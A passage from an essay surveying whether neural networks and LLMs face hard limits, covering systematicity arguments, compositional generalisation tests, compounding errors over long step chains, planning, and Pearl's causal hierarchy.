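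The philosopher Brian McLaughlin later put the last two steps as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. Connectionism is an inadequate theory of the mind if networks can't explain systematic thought, and it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory if they explain it by implementing symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the third step with a proposal by Hinton, in which a network has separate features for a person in each role. One feature might stand for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. These two features are no more related to each other than either is to a feature for "has a handle", so the network could learn a great deal about John as the lover without learning anything about John as the loved.

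People are not perfectly systematic either. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves point out that knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "the man kicked the bucket". But they can treat idioms as exceptions, because most sentences do work the way they describe.

More importantly, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't establish a hard limit, because it doesn't restrict what networks can compute. They accepted that networks can implement symbol systems and had no objection in principle to using them that way. Whether a network merely implements a symbol system matters to a psychologist who wants to know how the mind works, but an engineer would be happy with one that did, as long as it reasoned well. To get a limit on learning systems from the argument, someone would have to show that training never produces such a network.

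### Variables in *The Algebraic Mind*

In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that people extend universal rules to any item, which requires going beyond the space of the training examples, and that the kind of network popular in the 1990s could not learn to do so. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) developed the argument in terms of variables, which are placeholders such as x. A program following the rule f(x) = x copies any input, familiar or not.

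Suppose a learner sees that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. People say 1111 when asked what goes with 1111. Marcus trained a simple network, with one unit for each digit, on inputs that ended in 0, and it generally answered 1110 when given 1111.

This happens because the training procedure changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The last input digit was always 0, so its unit was never active and its connections never changed. The last output unit learned to stay off because 0 had always been the right answer there. What the network learned about the first three digits had no effect on the fourth. The network has a different bias from people, but its answer fits the data as well as theirs does, since "copy the input" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" agree on every training example.

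Marcus found the same problem with words. He trained a network, designed by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, to predict the next word in "a rose is a rose" and sentences with the same pattern about other flowers. People who read these and then see "a blicket is a" will say "blicket". The network didn't, because it had a separate unit for every word, and the unit for "blicket" had never been the correct output. Training it first on "the bee sniffs the blicket" didn't help.

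His claim covered only networks that both spread each variable over several units and learn by the usual method. A network that instead represents a whole number by the activity of a single unit can copy any number, because it has only one connection to set.

Marcus also argued that even babies learn abstract rules. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences that shared a pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The babies looked longer when they heard new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than when they heard new syllables in the familiar one, such as "wo fe wo". McClelland and Plaut, two psychologists who work with neural networks, replied that the babies could have been picking up statistical regularities in the sounds.

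Today's LLMs complete "a blicket is a" easily. Attention lets a transformer copy a word from earlier in the text, using the same parameters for every word. LLMs also split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. Marcus can reply that copying whatever word is in a certain position is itself an operation over a variable, so the transformer succeeds by implementing one. That may be right, but people designed attention without writing in the rule for roses and blickets, which the network learned in training.

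### Tests from 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, an experimental test of the old argument. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and must write out the actions, WALK WALK. The roughly 21,000 commands combine a few verbs with words such as "twice", "around" and "and". When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, their recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, got 99.8% right. But when the training commands included "jump" only on its own and the other verbs in every kind of combination, the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, no network got more than about a fifth right.

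*-CFQ* (2020), which used questions to a database, found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations but did not solve the problem at any size tested. Larger models didn't reliably help. In 2022 work described in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), models trained further on a task generally did no better, or did worse, as their size increased. Models that learned from examples in the prompt improved with size, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

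In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI code model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into simpler ones. The model then got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the long commands. With ordinary chain-of-thought examples, it had got only 16%. Its training data was a huge amount of text and code, which covered far more combinations than the data used to train Lake and Baroni's networks and may have included SCAN itself.

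In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni returned to the problem by training a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In each one, the network saw a few examples and had to work out the meaning of new combinations, so training rewarded combining parts in general rather than learning any particular combination. On a new language, the network did about as well as people, who were right roughly 80% of the time, and it made similar mistakes. *The AI Compositionality Debate* emphasises that it did this without any explicit rules for combining parts. The network also got more than 99% right on SCAN's "jump" test, but it failed completely on the longer commands. GPT-4, the strongest LLM at the time, got at most 58% right on the invented language, and its score varied with how the researchers presented it.

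The same year, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT models on multi-step problems in *Faith and Fate*. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They also tried Einstein's riddle, in which clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" determine who lives where and owns what. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four houses and four attributes, and none with five houses and five attributes. They then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It did very well on problems like those in training, which included three-digit numbers times three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, but it was right only 2% of the time on four-digit numbers times three-digit numbers.

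These scores soon went out of date. In informal tests by the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that writes long chains of thought, handled numbers of up to about nine digits, and o3-mini handled about thirteen in early 2025. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues built a successor to the riddle test from 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses. In their 2025 results, o1 solved 81% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved 32%. But o1 solved fewer than half of the largest puzzles. The right method works for numbers and puzzles of any size, so when these models failed, they were either not following it or making mistakes while following it.

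Some of the failures with numbers come from how a transformer represents position. Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave a model extra information about the place of each digit and trained it to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, while a model without that information managed about 3%.

In October 2024, Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh tested whether LLMs follow the logic of school mathematics problems. For their test, GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 problems from a popular collection into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Marcus, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that changing names could alter results by about 10%. That was true of weaker models, but GPT-4o's average hardly changed.

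A second version added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by about 17 percentage points for o1-preview, the best model tested. This is stronger evidence than the changed names, because a model that understood the question would have ignored the clause. The weakness persisted in 2025, when Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant remark about cats to a mathematics problem could more than double a reasoning model's error rate.

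### How much the training data have to cover

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested written steps under tighter control by training small models from scratch on strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

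On combinations from training, the models were always right. On new ones they almost never got both the steps and the answer right:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice; replace then move; move then replace | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace then move | Move then replace | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, the order of the steps doesn't affect the answer, so the model could follow the order it had learned and still be right. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two larger LLMs that Zhao and colleagues trained further on the same tasks.

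"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" concludes that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. It supports this with a theorem that the error on new problems is at most the training error, plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test data, plus a small allowance for chance. But this is only an upper limit on the error. When the training and test problems don't overlap at all, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so even a model that generalised perfectly would satisfy the theorem. The evidence for the conclusion therefore has to come from the paper's experiments.

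These models failed in the experiments, but their training did little to favor a general rule. It contained only two operations and at most three combinations of them. The models also recovered quickly when Zhao and colleagues added the missing combination to further training at a ratio of only about 0.00015.

Other experiments suggest that success depends on how varied the training data are. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations as the model and the data grow, provided the training data cover the range of tasks well enough. They also proved that the number of units a network needs can grow in proportion to the number of parts, not the number of combinations. A task that can include or leave out each of 20 parts has about a million combinations, but the network doesn't need a million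 units. When their networks generalised, the researchers could identify the parts of the task from a weighted sum of the networks' internal activity. So the networks had learned something like the separate parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn said such networks lacked.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations of properties. More varied combinations fixed this, even when the total number of images stayed the same, but more images of the same combinations did not. A robot learner in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) showed a similar pattern. It practised a third of the commands its vocabulary allowed and then tried the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised commands when it had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but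 on only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns.

Increasing model size alone may not improve performance on new combinations. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles that combine simple transformations, found no noticeable improvement when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. This doesn't contradict Redhardt and colleagues, because the training set stayed at 100,000 examples and even the largest model was tiny compared with an LLM.

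Marcus could accept most of these findings. "Cover the range of tasks" is close to his own statement that networks generalise within the space of their training examples and not outside it. But this condition now rules out less than it did. A model trained on much of the internet has seen most words in most kinds of sentence, so very few everyday problems resemble SCAN's "jump". The condition matters more for new ideas, which by definition have not appeared in many combinations.

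### Which failures remain

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) bring together several hundred studies in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Among other failures, they describe models that have learned two facts but fail to combine them, and models that solve two mathematics problems separately but not when one depends on the other. They also list miscounting, wrong middle digits in long multiplications, and answers that change when someone reorders the options or renames a character.

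They call many of these failures "fundamental", by which they mean that the failures usually come from the architecture and appear across many tasks. Their examples show that this can be too strong. One is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" in training can't answer a question that requires "B is A". It affects models in the GPT family but not BERT, which is also a transformer. BERT learns to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, so the cause seems to be training that always runs from left to right. Developers can reduce the problem by adding reversed sentences to the training data.

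Most of the studies in the review date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models still miscounted, and they name o1 and o3-mini among the models with notable weaknesses in physics problems. Irrelevant material also still distracted reasoning models. However, Understanding AI reported that independent mathematicians had checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That proof could not have been copied from anything in the training data, so the best system can now combine known ideas in new ways, at least where software can check each step. The proof shows what the system can do at its best, but a model capable of such a proof could still often go wrong on easy problems, which is what the irrelevant-clause test measures.

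### What counts as neurosymbolic

Many of these failures disappear when a model can run code. Brooker (2025), a software engineer, gives the example of counting the r's in a word. An LLM may miscount, but it can easily write a one-line program that counts correctly for any word. Brooker thinks people should judge what the whole system can do, and adds that a program is often far cheaper and faster even when the LLM could do the task alone.

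Marcus regards this as a victory for his side. In a July 2025 essay, he argues that OpenAI adopted his approach in 2023, when it released a feature that lets an LLM write and run Python programs. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. He also points to xAI's Grok 4, which did much better on a hard exam when it could use tools. Hinton had told a G7 audience in 2018 that neurosymbolic hybrids were like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. He said recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

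In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he compares to classical symbolic AI. But most software products contain long files of if-then rules, and the length of this one doesn't show that it does the reasoning. Finding out would require testing the same harness (the code around the model) with a weaker model, and the same model with a simpler harness. An LLM from 2019 would have been a poor programmer even with access to Python, so better networks account for much of the improvement since then.

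Marcus has better evidence from a Tufts University robotics experiment, which compared hybrid and purely neural systems on the same task. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that a network joined to a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built.

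The word "neurosymbolic" covers both the Tufts system and a network with a code interpreter, which causes much of the confusion. In the Tufts system, people supplied a planner suited to the puzzle. With a code interpreter, people supply a general tool, and the network has to decide when to use it and write a new program for each task.

One of two reasonable views is that a network that has learned to write and run programs supports the original argument. A program that counts letters works on words nobody has tried because it has a variable for the word. If the network could apply the rule reliably by itself, it would not need the interpreter. On this view, the system is systematic because it contains symbols, as the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma predicts.

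The other view is that it counts against the argument, because writing the program is itself a test of systematic generalisation. The network has to combine familiar commands, loops and variables in a way that suits a new problem, and the interpreter will run the program even if it is wrong. Although people wrote the interpreter, the network learned to program by training on data. So even if symbols are necessary, a learning system can learn to use them.

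The second view is more convincing on hard limits. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the human mind may still be correct, since an LLM with Python doesn't show how people think. Marcus is probably right that explicit symbols make a system more reliable. But if every success by a network counts as an implementation of symbols, no result could refute the claim that reasoning requires them. Marcus makes a more testable claim in the same 2025 essay, that the code LLMs write still depends heavily on similarity to their training examples and often fails on unfamiliar problems.

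## Whether errors pile up in long chains of steps

A model that has learned the right rule can still make mistakes while applying it, and a long problem gives it many chances to do so. LeCun argues that this dooms LLMs. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token builds on the earlier ones. Suppose every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the errors are independent, and the model can't repair them. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

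(1 − e)ⁿ

which falls exponentially as n grows. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he admitted in 2024 that independence is "a very strong assumption". He thought developers could make errors rarer by training a model on the questions people usually ask, but that they could never cover all the others. He hasn't dropped the argument. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that such models "are doomed", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported.

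The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of the formula. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move d disks, the player moves the top d − 1 aside, moves the largest, and then moves the d − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so d disks take 2ᵈ − 1 moves.

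Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. If a player has a 1% chance of error on each move, the probability of making all 1,023 correctly is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 0.003%. If the player instead makes three independent tries at each move and chooses the majority answer, the move is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 74%.

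| Disks | Moves | One try per move | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 93% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 74% | 99% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.003% |

With nine tries per move, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error would rise to about 99%. Voting on each move also takes much less computation than starting again, since a player who repeated the whole ten-disk puzzle until one attempt was perfect would need about 29,000 attempts on average. In the same interview, LeCun called it "incredibly wasteful" to generate many answers and pick the best, which is true of complete answers but much less true of single steps.

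Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer and the tries don't share the same mistake. Checking can help even when voting can't. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula assumes errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and unrecoverable. Suppose instead that a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance per step of getting back. The probability that it is on track then levels off at 0.2/(0.01 + 0.2), about 95%, however long the task is. Miranda proposes testing which of the two descriptions better fits LLMs that work with a verifier.

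The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 suggests that learning systems can recover from errors in long chains of steps. The Hindustan Times put the proof's length at about 17 million lines of Lean, and Understanding AI reported that independent mathematicians had found every step valid. Lean rejects invalid steps, so whoever is writing a proof has a chance to fix them.

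The formula also isn't specific to LLMs. A person who got 1% of moves wrong and never looked back would do just as badly.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiment on long chains comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested LLMs on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and a program checked every move. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used:

- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
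- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

They mainly compared models that write a long chain of thought with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

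On easy puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but near that point they also began to get shorter, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation".

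In a further trial, the researchers put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take much less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search that backs up at dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to find the solution.

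A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly even if its error rate per move stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Squaring that gives about 3%, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and R1 did collapse at nine disks. A model that understood the puzzle perfectly but made a mistake about once every 150 moves would have a similar record.

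The same explanation doesn't work for River Crossing. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, sometimes as early as the fourth move. Even within Tower of Hanoi, it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the models fail because the puzzle is unfamiliar, as in the experiments on new combinations, and length has little to do with it.

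Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But they also note that success on the Tower of Hanoi is p to the power of the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right, and that this leads to a sharp collapse. A reasoner who knows the algorithm but occasionally slips would therefore collapse sharply too.

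### Objections and answers

The most widely shared reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen published and Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argues that the experiment failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. Models can take some account of how much they can write, so they may stop early when a solution is too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The comment adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

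Marcus dismisses this reply as an error-ridden joke and finds the other replies weak too. But the impossible puzzles were a real mistake. In an appendix to the revised paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues say that the puzzle changes considerably with six or more pairs and needs a boat that holds four. They dropped those cases and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that neither change affects their main finding, since the models had mostly failed at three pairs.

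The paper also has a good answer to the objection that models failed because they ran out of room to write. The full solution for eight disks has 255 moves, which fits far below the token limit, and the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves. The limit may still have mattered for the largest puzzle kept in the study, which had twelve disks and takes 4,095 moves. At ten tokens per move, one complete list is about 41,000 tokens, and the prompt told models to write complete lists in their drafts as well as in the answer.

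Some critics blamed the way LLMs pick tokens partly at random, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran R1 with the randomness turned off. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness had helped it slightly. That rules out random choice as the main cause, though a model can still make mistakes without it.

The models also had no tools, and any of them could probably have written a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. That is a fair reason to ban tools from their experiment. They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could write complex code, but writing a program can take far fewer steps than running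 it. Their own algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi takes about a dozen lines for any number of disks.

Others objected that few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and that nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Marcus had already granted that many people fail with eight disks, and answered that we build computers to do what people can't do reliably. He also says that people who master the puzzle develop more robust solutions. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people, so their study can't settle whether he's right. Marcus's broader conclusion, that LLMs are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, is right for tasks like this one. But it would be equally true of people, so it doesn't establish a limit on reasoning.

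### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, without also testing how well they make one. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond a list they gave the models, which matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

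Almost all the models got the first turn right. Qwen3-32B was the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, but when it had to answer directly, more than half of its runs contained at least one mistake by the 15th turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could do a single step almost perfectly.

LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, but the models' error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with new ones, some of them wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a pattern of earlier mistakes. Very large models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse when it contained errors.

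So errors can pile up even faster than LeCun assumed. But reasoning models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right rather than for continuing the text, and because these models work out each turn afresh.

They then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models couldn't get past six. With one, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, its result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

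The formula also gives grounds for optimism. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current LLMs, not as inherent properties of transformers. They also note that addition is an easy case, because a model could in principle add the numbers in any order.

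### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, solved it in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used no tools and ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long chains of thought.

Every move was a separate request to the model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

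If the right answer has probability p and there is one rival answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If one try in 1,000 is wrong and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle is solved about 99.9% of the time. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task takes only slightly more computation per move. But the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves in each request, because long answers rarely match exactly.

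The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In a trial, the model attempted the same 10,000 moves twice and got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious responses made repeated errors on the same move less common.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped much less, increasing the number of additions per turn only slightly. This is probably because they voted on the total after many additions, when most of the answers might already have been wrong in different ways.

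People supplied almost all of the planning in the million-step result. They split the puzzle into single moves and decided what each request should contain. They also supplied the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction on every other move and, in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues did this to study execution separately from what they call insight. LLMs suggest this strategy most often when nobody provides one, so a model could probably have supplied it.

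MAKER therefore refutes the claim that any LLM must fail on a long enough chain of steps, but only for tasks that someone can divide into steps the model usually gets right. It doesn't show how often a model can find such a division itself. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with LLMs that split up long multiplications themselves, but they don't know which important problems are hard to split.

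### Whether LLMs can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that LLMs can't make plans unaided. An LLM does the same amount of computing for each token, however hard the problem is, whereas finding a plan may require a long search. He concluded that LLMs retrieve something like a plan they have seen before. To test this, he and his colleagues gave GPT-4 Blocks World problems in plain words and got correct plans about a third of the time. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, GPT-4 solved almost none, although the problems were logically the same and the change wouldn't affect a conventional planning program.

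He also found that LLMs were poor at checking their own plans. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which the LLM suggests a plan, conventional verifiers check it, and any errors go back to the LLM for another attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocks World problems in one test and 70% of a set of delivery problems, but only 10% of the Blocks World problems with changed names. LeCun's formula no longer applies here because the LLM can fix errors the verifier finds, but the verifier can't help much if the LLM never suggests a good plan.

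OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, weakened Kambhampati's case. In 2024 his own group found that it solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocks World problems and 52.8% of versions with the names changed. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only about 24%. Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models do more than retrieve plans. He thinks that developers have trained some of the verifier's knowledge into them, but that the models can't guarantee a correct plan as the verifier can.

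He also warns against treating a chain of thought as a record of how the model reasoned. In 2025 his group trained small models to solve mazes, some of them on worked steps from different mazes. Those models still found paths about as well as models trained on the right steps.

In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. Changing the names in the problems still lowered its score, though by less than for earlier models. "LLMs can't plan" was a reasonable description of GPT-4, but it is no longer true in general. Kambhampati's advice to check plans with a separate program is still sound, since a model that is usually right doesn't guarantee that any given plan is correct.

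Robots are further behind. The vision-language-action models that control them turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In September 2026, Chavan, Shi and colleagues still called these models brittle on long procedures in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*. The Tufts experiment that Marcus cites tested one such model, π0, on a simulated robot arm with blocks instead of disks.

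In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) further trained two versions of the neural model π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received correct instructions for each step from a planner. The better version solved the three-block puzzle 34% of the time, compared with 95% for the hybrid, and both versions of π0 always failed with four blocks. Training π0 also took nearly 100 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

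The hybrid learned the rules from only 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a complete solution, although people had labelled the steps and supplied the planning program. π0 learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions.

This is good evidence for the hybrid on this puzzle, but weaker evidence about reasoning. One version of π0 failed with four blocks even though it had a correct plan, so at least part of the problem was carrying out the movements. Duggan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and two smaller models, but only to write plans from pictures and not to control the robot, so the 34% is a result about π0 rather than LLMs in general.

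A planner can also help a general model not trained for the task. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that handles both images and text looks around a simulated home and records the few relevant facts in a formal language. A conventional planner then works out the actions. The combination succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, depending on the model. Small models with the planner were more reliable than much larger ones that kept track of everything themselves, even when the larger ones could write out their reasoning.

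## Whether cause and effect can be learned from text

A planner needs to know what each action will do. People helped supply that knowledge in the robot experiments, but a system working on its own must get it from data. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation. He long argued that no amount of the data most learning systems train on can supply this knowledge.

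### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions about the world into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate them with medical examples:

1. Seeing: what does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
2. Doing: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
3. Imagining: I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but was it the aspirin that stopped it?

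Observation is enough to answer questions about what tends to occur together, and experiments can answer questions about what happens when someone intervenes. Questions about what would have happened otherwise go beyond what an experiment can test directly. If someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, nobody can go back and leave out the aspirin to see whether the headache would have ended anyway.

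Two lights, X and Y, are enough to show the gap between seeing and doing. In one world, X comes on at random half the time, and a wire makes Y match it 90% of the time. In the other, there is no wire, and a hidden coin toss controls both lights. X always shows the result of the toss, and Y shows it correctly 90% of the time.

| | X controls Y | A hidden coin controls both |
|---|---|---|
| The lights match | 90% | 90% |
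| Y is on when X happens to be on | 90% | 90% |
| Y is on when someone forces X on | 90% | 50% |

Pearl writes do(X = 1) for the case where X is forced on. In both worlds P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. An observer could not tell the worlds apart even with a billion records of the lights, because the records look the same in both. Someone who could force X on twenty times would nearly always find out which world they were in, since Y would come on about 18 times in one and about 10 in the other.

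The mistake can be dangerous in medicine. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug saves the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who have it, so the drug looks much better than it is.

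The causal hierarchy theorem shows how general this problem is. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a world by its hidden factors, their probabilities, and a rule for how each visible quantity depends on the others. They show that for every such world, another one produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. They usually build it by letting one hidden factor control everything, as the coin controls the lights. Experiments have a similar limit. For a world picked at random, the probability that experiments could settle every question about imagining is zero.

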